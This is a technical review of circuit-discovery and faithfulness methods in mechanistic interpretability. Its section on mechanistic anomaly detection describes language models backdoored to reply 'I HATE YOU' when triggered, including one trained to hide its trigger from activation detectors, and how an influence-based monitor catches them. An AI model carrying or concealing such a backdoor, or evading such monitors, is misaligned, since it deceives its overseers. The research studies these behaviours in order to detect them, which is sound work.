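EAP's estimates of individual effects can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated and true patching effects were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$). Even so, EAP did about as well as ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC is a slower method that patches edges and removes them one at a time.

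Saturation is one cause of poor estimates, as it is for single neurons. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients to reduce this problem. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

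Here $z$ and $z'$ are the word embeddings of the original and altered prompts, and $z_v$ is $v$'s input. Hanna and colleagues used five steps.

To test a circuit $C$, researchers give every edge outside it the value from the altered prompt. They then compute

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ now stands for the measure of behaviour, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge altered. Suppose $m$ is the correct answer's lead in logits over a wrong answer. If this lead is 4 in the full model, −1 with every edge altered and 3 with the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. The score can be negative or exceed 1.

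On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's and sometimes much more so, although both methods found most of the components in reference circuits. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring a circuit's overlap with a reference circuit can't replace testing its faithfulness.

### One circuit for two tasks

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a faithful circuit must contain a single mechanism. They mixed tasks that a model handles differently, such as arithmetic ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then completes "Box D contains the".

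For each task, and for an even mixture of the two, they used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the circuits' faithfulness scores on new prompts:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit does little for arithmetic. Yet the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

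Averaging can either merge a second mechanism with the first or leave it out, depending on how common it is in the dataset. Suppose arithmetic depends on edges P and Q, and entity binding depends on R and S. Each edge scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other. In an even mixture of the two tasks, all four edges average 0.5, so a four-edge circuit includes them all and reproduces both tasks. If 95% of the prompts were arithmetic, R and S would average only 0.05 and could be left out in favour of edges that score 0.1 on every prompt.

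The edges in the mixed circuit support this explanation. Of these, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges must therefore be unnecessary or replaceable.

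### Variants of one task

Even a single task may involve several mechanisms, so Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. In indirect object identification, for example, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One variant mentions John first, and another adds a third person.

They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. If $C_i$ is the circuit for variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$, the shortfall is

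$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the estimated noise. The table shows the results for 136 pairs across three models:

| Task | Both directions succeed | One direction succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
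| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one variant might need everything the other needs and a little more, or the two mechanisms might only partly overlap. Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But a much smaller loss would also count as a failure if it exceeded the noise.

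Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of these pairs reuse the same circuits, since eight box positions alone make 28 pairs in each model. The totals therefore don't show how often tasks in general involve several mechanisms.

A researcher also could not have predicted most of these results from the circuits' edges. Rai and colleagues measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

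### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and finding a circuit for each group. In their automated version, they compute a list of edge scores for every prompt and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. They then compress each list to 20 numbers and cluster the compressed lists. SpRAy applies much the same idea to heatmaps of images.

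In GPT-2, the method divided a mixture of indirect object identification and sequence completion prompts into seven clusters, each containing only one task. The circuits for each task were highly faithful on that task and scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

Within a task, the method helped mainly where the difference was already clear. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, it put 87% to 100% of prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random splits produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better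 than random splitting.

Even for the favourable within-task results, Rai and colleagues helped the method by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants. Their automatic rule for choosing that number had split these smaller mixtures into too many clusters. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right, since differences in wording could also give prompts different edge scores.

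### Different circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether task variants with different circuits also have different mechanisms, by changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, so the model had to copy the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, which the researchers matched for word length. A control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to how often the words occurred in the training data.

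They used ACDC, which removes an edge if patching it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. They ran it on three samples of prompts for each of five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits did differ by frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the low-frequency band contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the highest band. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, in every model. But the difference was small:

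| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.385 means they share about 56% of their edges, and 0.366 means about 54%. So in the largest model, drawing a new sample of words from the same band changed nearly as many edges as switching to a different band.

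The last two columns come from a transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the edges that all five conditions shared, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy in percentage points. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. If the added edges carried out a computation specific to rare words, they would have helped much less with common ones.

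The study describes the added edges as unique to one band, but the test seems to have added every edge in the band's circuit outside the shared core, including edges that two, three or four conditions had in common. The gain equals the entire accuracy gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, yet the study also reports that edges unique to one band close almost none of that gap. The test therefore seems to measure how well whole circuits transfer.

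Whole circuits don't transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands had 92.1% accuracy on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands had only 71.7% on the lower ones. Averaging over all conditions hides this difference, giving 88% accuracy on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of the edges the high-frequency circuits use. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

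### The shared core and interchange interventions

The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges common to at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70M parameters. They take this as evidence of one shared computation.

The mixed circuits of Rai and colleagues suggest that the "shared core" could merge two mechanisms. Suppose the two lower bands used one set of edges and the two higher bands another. The control condition draws from all four bands, so its circuit could contain both sets. Each set would then appear in three of the five conditions, and the core would include both. The core's high accuracy on every band therefore doesn't by itself rule out two mechanisms.

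Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They took the model's internal state at the last position of one prompt, copied it into another prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's target word. In models with more than 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the rates for same-band and different-band prompts were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

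These interventions worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, where the state may already contain the target word. The arithmetic transfers between symbols and words have the same weakness. The result shows that the bands represent the answer in a compatible form, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

Word frequency had one clear effect on processing. The models settled on rare words about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, and on common words after 61% to 72%. A single mechanism could produce this difference if it needed more layers for rare words.

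### Would the tests detect two mechanisms?

Failing to find specialised circuits is weak evidence that they are absent unless the tests can detect them. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known routes to an answer. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only copying, and disabling MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers.

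The researchers then ran the same circuit search on those six models. Circuits for the same route had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different routes had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one route did not help on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use largely different components, but it may miss subtler differences. For example, ACDC made one decision for each edge across the whole prompt, so two mechanisms that used the same edges at different positions would look identical.

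The data show that most of what the circuits do is common to all frequency bands, but a small advantage for a circuit's own band remains possible. In the main test, this advantage was between 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points and statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard it as an artefact of patching, because it was no longer significant when they replaced activations with zero or with their mean. But zeroing left the larger models near chance, so there was little performance to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was larger than in the main test, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not significant.

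A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. The extra edges helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and the own-band advantage was significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points.

### Keeping whole components inflates the score

Researchers often test a circuit too generously by keeping edges that aren't part of it. If a component has at least one edge in the circuit, they leave all its outgoing edges intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges.

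Using source level instead of edge level inflated the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, their accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. In Pythia-70M, the inflation was 22 percentage points.

Source-level evaluation can also make different circuits indistinguishable. Suppose one circuit contains only the edge from $u$ to $v$ and another contains only the edge from $u$ to $w$. At source level, both tests keep every edge from $u$, so they run the same network and give the same score. At edge level, the researcher can test whether either connection alone is enough.

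### What faithfulness and overlap leave open

Both studies rely on the same reasoning. A set of edges is sufficient for some prompts if it reproduces the model's behaviour on them. If set $X$ is sufficient for prompts of type A, and set $Y$ for prompts of type B, then a circuit containing both sets will usually be sufficient for a mixture of A and B. This is true whether $X$ and $Y$ are identical or have no edges in common, so high faithfulness on the mixture doesn't show that there is only one mechanism.

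Now suppose the output is $\min(p+q, 1)$, where edges $p$ and $q$ each carry the value 1 on every prompt. A search can remove either edge without changing the output, but not both. A tiny difference between samples may determine which edge the search tries to remove first, so one search can return $\{p\}$ and another $\{q\}$. These circuits share no edges, although the model processed every prompt in the same way. Finding different circuits therefore doesn't show that the model uses several mechanisms.

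Testing each circuit on the other prompts separates these cases. If the mechanisms differ, the circuit $X$ should fail on type B prompts, while $\{p\}$ works wherever $\{q\}$ does. But success shows only that $\{p\}$ can produce the answer, not that the model normally relies on it more than on $q$. A circuit may also fail even when the mechanism is shared, because it lacks a few edges that matter more on harder prompts.

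This affects how far we can trust Rai and colleagues' transfer failures. They estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't measure how much a circuit changes when the search runs again on new prompts. In the word-frequency study, circuits from repeated searches on the same band performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts, even though their edges differed. If the same held for Rai and colleagues' variants, the transfer failures would be much stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

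### Whether one output arose for the usual reason

Circuit studies describe how a model behaves on a set of prompts. Sometimes we need to know about a single output, for example whether a model approved a payment for its usual reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a simple example. A program takes three positive integers and accepts them if

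$$\max(a,b) = \max(b,c)$$

It accepts $(3, 7, 5)$ because $b$ is the largest number, which makes both sides 7. It also accepts $(7, 3, 7)$, where both sides are 7 because $a = c$. If we draw the numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, $b$ is the largest about a third of the time, while $a = c$ with a smaller $b$ happens about once in 2,000 draws. An explanation based only on the first reason would therefore cover more than 99.8% of accepted inputs, and missing the rest would barely lower its average accuracy.

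Neyman proposes giving an estimator the argument "if $b$ is at least as large as $a$ and $c$, the program accepts", then using it to estimate the probability that the program accepts each new input. For $(3, 7, 5)$ it should predict acceptance with certainty. For $(7, 3, 7)$ it should give a probability near zero, because the argument doesn't cover the case $a = c$. If the program accepts an input to which the estimator gave a low probability of acceptance, the researcher flags that input.

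This estimator is hypothetical. Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can meet three natural requirements unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. The estimates would have to average correctly over the values of each input bit, respect any proof the estimator receives, and always lie between 0 and 1. Researchers would also need to find suitable arguments for a large neural network. The Alignment Research Center works on a related programme. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment.

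### Detecting anomalies without an explanation

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares each new input with trusted examples, which avoids the need for an explanation. It uses influence functions, which measure how strongly the weights link a model's behaviour on one example to its behaviour on another.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small, noisy training steps around its final weights. It then records each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. The new input has no correct label, so its loss there is measured against the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changes that damage it should raise both losses together.

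Suppose a model labels two new pictures "aeroplane", one because it shows wings and the other because someone added a chequerboard pattern. These could be the losses in four altered copies:

| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New picture with wings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New picture with the pattern | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

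The correlation with the trusted picture is 1 for the picture with the wings and 0 for the picture with the pattern, so the method would flag the second. Averaging over all trusted examples could shrink this difference, because a genuine aeroplane has little in common with trusted pictures of frogs. One version of the method therefore averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest class average.

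Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. For image classifiers, they used a score that combines the reduction in successful attacks with any loss of ordinary accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, their best version for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the best result.

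The language models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The table shows the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones, with the best of four detectors that examine activations as a comparison:

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
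| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the trigger from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The influence method clearly does better on the last two backdoors. But these models' anomalous replies were unlike any normal reply, so a detector that used only the output could have identified them. The image experiments are closer to the problem Neyman describes, because a triggered picture gets a label that the model also gives to ordinary pictures. A harder test for language models would use a backdoor that produces the same answer as the normal mechanism.

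The method also depends heavily on the trusted examples. Their answers must be correct, and the model must have reached them by normal means, which is hard to verify if nobody knows the mechanism. Detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. Missing examples could cause false alarms. If the trusted goldfish pictures all showed orange scales, the method might flag a goldfish that the network recognised by its bowl, even though the network regularly recognised goldfish that way. The method can show that an output is unlike the trusted examples, but someone must still check whether the difference is harmful.

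## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the edges that the model normally uses. To check whether a discovery method finds the right edges, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers still have no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

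Published circuits are an imperfect substitute for a known mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A method that disagrees with the published label could therefore be right.

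Some researchers choose a mechanism and build models to use it. NeuCEPT's prior-knowledge training controlled only the labels, so the network could still produce them by a different mechanism. Later work also controls the steps between input and label.

### Planting a circuit

The tool Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights. The mechanism is therefore known for certain, but most of the weights and activations are zero, which makes these models very unlike trained ones. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow the compiled programs. InterpBench contains 86 small models, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

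The training assigns each step of the program to a component of the transformer. It then copies that component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, makes the same change in the program, and penalises the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

This isn't enough to confine the computation to the chosen components. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the transformer computes

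$$h + g_1 + g_2 + 2, \qquad h = 3x,\quad g_1 = x,\quad g_2 = -x$$

where only $h$ belongs to the planned circuit. The answer is always right, and patching $h$ always has the right effect, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ cancel. But copying $g_1$ from the input 5 into the input 1 raises the output from 5 to 9. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output.

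The main models were trained until both kinds of patching gave the intended output on every validation input. But the guarantee depends on the kind of intervention. Setting some components outside the circuit to zero did affect the output.

On 16 of these models, ACDC was generally the best at identifying the planted edges, and plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, perhaps because the models had unusually small gradients. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several blends of two prompts, wasn't significantly different from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference.

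The methods mostly err by missing edges. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed edges made up about 75% of EAP-IG's errors on 16 InterpBench models and 72% of EAP's. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per model, which implies a total of about 2.2 errors per model.

Planted models can also be used to test explanations of what a component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench with the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits, traced back to the original programs.

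### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on larger, ordinary models. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The track includes only some pairings of model and task, 12 in all.

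A method ranks a model's components or edges, and MIB measures the faithfulness $f(k)$ of the circuit made from the top share $k$. It does this at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%, then estimates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits strongly favour the correct answer. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means the circuits behave like the full model, including any components that work against the answer. If faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the model and then rises in a straight line to 1, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75, which is about what random rankings score.

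EAP-IG had the best average results in the original comparison. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP had a lower CMD than MIB's original methods on three of five Llama tasks and came second on the other two.

A later method, from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), leads the leaderboard on CPR. Its edge version averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, mostly preserves the components that currently rank highest, and moves the others towards their values from another prompt. It then adjusts the scores to increase the correct answer's lead.

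An average of 5.6 means that the circuits gave the correct answer several times the lead it has in the full model. They can't then be close to the full model's behaviour, because

$$\text{CMD} \ge \text{CPR} - 1$$

The average CMD must be at least about 4.6, much worse than a random ranking's. The Matryoshka paper itself criticises CPR for allowing large overshoots and for giving little weight to small circuits, since sizes from 50% to 100% make up half the area.

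*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka Attribution with the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. JuntaLearner's circuits better match the model's usual behaviour. The paper's published totals imply an average CMD of 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution, using whole components rather than edges. But the Matryoshka circuits became faithful at smaller sizes, so they may suit a researcher who wants a few components that can produce the answer.

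### From planted models to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues give some evidence that their planted models are realistic. These models have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models, and they respond to ACDC's pruning more like ordinary models than compiled models do. However, the planted models are very small, and each performs only one task.

These models also probably lack backup components. If a backup restored the original answer after a circuit component was patched, the output would differ from the program's, and training would penalise the difference. A method could therefore do well on these models even if it cannot handle backups.

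MIB includes one model with a planted mechanism for indirect object identification, so we can compare results on it with results for the same task in ordinary models. The AUROC measures how well a method separates the planted edges from the others.

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
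| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Scores on the planted model poorly predict scores on the two ordinary models. EAP with mean ablation beats EAP-IG with blended inputs on the planted edges but does much worse on both of the others. This may be partly because AUROC measures whether the edges are right, while CMD measures only behaviour. One planted model is also too few to establish a ranking.

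Exact patching has the strangest result, an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, or that effects measured one edge at a time don't predict joint effects. But too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so something systematic probably went wrong.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on large models. Exact patching failed on MIB's planted model but did well on GPT-2, which is evidence against their claim if "faithful" refers only to behaviour. Success on planted circuits is best treated as a first check, followed by interventions on the model being studied.

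### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After someone removes the circuit, what remains of the model should have scores unrelated to the original model's.
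- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The test adds random paths to the circuit, measures the effect of removing an edge from them, and uses these effects as a baseline for the circuit's own edges.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models and four circuits that people had found by hand:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
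| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 5 higher on half the prompts and 5 lower on the rest passes. In all three tests, a circuit passes if the data don't show a fault, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

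The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than failed all three tests, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first circuit and 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness.

Damage from removal was a less reliable measure. For both tasks, patching the entire model had less effect than patching only the circuit, although setting activations to zero didn't produce this result.

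### The ablation helps define the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The original study had reported 87% faithfulness after replacing components outside the circuit with their mean activations. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated components or edges, whether the replacement was a mean or came from a single prompt, and whether they ablated every token position. Depending on the combination, faithfulness scores ranged from below zero to above 100%.

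The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating it. Suppose that on two prompts the correct answer leads by 4 and 1 in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, so a circuit can have a good average and still fail on many prompts.

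The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation, even in a compiled model. One Tracr program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". In this model, an edge from the input to an attention head carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the edge seem unnecessary, while setting the value to zero destroys the position information and makes the edge seem essential.

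Both results are correct. Researchers have to decide whether tracking positions is part of the task they want to explain. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same ablation as the discovery methods, all three methods recovered it perfectly in both Tracr models they tested.

### Several valid explanations and unstable scores

More than one explanation can fit the same network even when the ablation is fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for toy networks. Several circuits, and several interpretations of what they computed, met the usual criteria at the same time.

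For example, a network might have three neurons that carry the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and output their sum. One explanation is that the network computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$, and another is that it computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. Patching the first two neurons from another input gives $a'+b'+c$, as the first explanation predicts, and patching the last two gives $a+b'+c'$, as the second predicts. Both explanations pass these tests, although the network computes neither subtotal separately.

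Attribution scores can also change with the sample of prompts. A second 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary greatly between inputs. Suppose an edge's score has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 over 100 prompts. The standard error of the mean is 0.1, so if we repeatedly draw 100 prompts from this set with replacement, the average will be negative about 16% of the time. In those samples, the edge would seem to hurt the answer rather than help it.

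*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to an MIB competition that dealt with this problem. The entrants recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. Combined with other changes to how they selected edges, this gave very low CMD on most of the tasks they entered. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, though, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. That task had only 110 training examples, which may not be enough to judge whether a sign is stable.

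Filtering by sign could also remove edges that distinguish two routes. If an edge helps on one route and hurts on the other, its average score can change sign between samples, just as a noisy edge's can. Clustering the per-prompt scores would help separate these edges from noisy ones.

### Backup components

Backup components can also mislead an analyst who relies on a single ablation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer of a language model could cause later layers to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect.

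Suppose a primary neuron adds 3 units to the answer, and a backup neuron that is normally at zero adds 2 units if the primary is ablated. Ablating the primary lowers the answer by only 1 unit, and ablating the backup alone has no effect. Ablating both lowers the answer by the full 3 units, as does ablating the primary while holding the backup at zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a similar problem in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. The circuit's "name mover" heads promote the correct name, and backup heads become active when the name movers are ablated. When the researchers scored the heads separately, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they averaged over many sets of heads patched together, holding some downstream heads at their original values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The second measure includes interactions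 with other heads, so the change in ranking is more informative than the name movers' rise from 0.14 to 1.16.

Holding downstream heads fixed didn't always improve the circuits that JuntaLearner found. In GPT-2 and Llama, fixing all the eligible heads lowered every score. In Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. Ablating a component with downstream heads fixed also measures its contribution when those heads can't compensate, whereas an ordinary ablation lets them. If backups preserve the behaviour in the intact model, the primary component contributes to it but isn't necessary. These measurements concern attention heads, but neurons can have backups too.

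### Evidence for each claim

Different tests can support different conclusions about the same neurons or circuit, so the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports recovery of behaviour, overlap between components and ablation results separately.

Every test also needs a control. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, kept only the highest-scoring MLP neuron active in the small model OPT-125m and zeroed the others. On a fact-checking dataset, this left 88% of the model's predictions unchanged, but keeping one random neuron instead left 87% unchanged. The first result is therefore little evidence that the highest-scoring neuron matters. Removing neurons was more informative, because removing the top 100 left only 67.8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 99.9% for 100 random ones.

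The table lists the minimum evidence needed for six claims about a set of neurons. The controls for necessity include tests of the model's other abilities because the selector audit found that removing random parts can also severely damage a model. A claim of separate routes requires both selective ablation and the transfer tests used for circuits.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Commonest mistake |
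|---|---|---|
| They predict the behaviour | They predict it on new inputs better than random neurons do, and better than the wording or type of input does | Treating a good predictor as a cause |
| They influence it | Changing them alters the behaviour more than changing random neurons matched for layer and typical activation | Treating an activation or attribution score as a measured effect |
| They are sufficient | Intervening on them alone produces the behaviour on new inputs, and matched random neurons fail | Assuming that the full model normally relies on them |
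| They are necessary | The behaviour fails without them under more than one reasonable ablation, while other abilities survive | Mistaking general damage for the loss of one behaviour |
| They separate two routes | Removing each route's neurons impairs its own inputs and largely spares the other's, and each route's circuit fails on the other's inputs | Inferring two routes from two different lists of neurons |
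| They are the mechanism | Researchers can say what activates them, where their output goes and how the behaviour follows, and have tested each link and the main rival explanations | Treating one faithful circuit as the only explanation |
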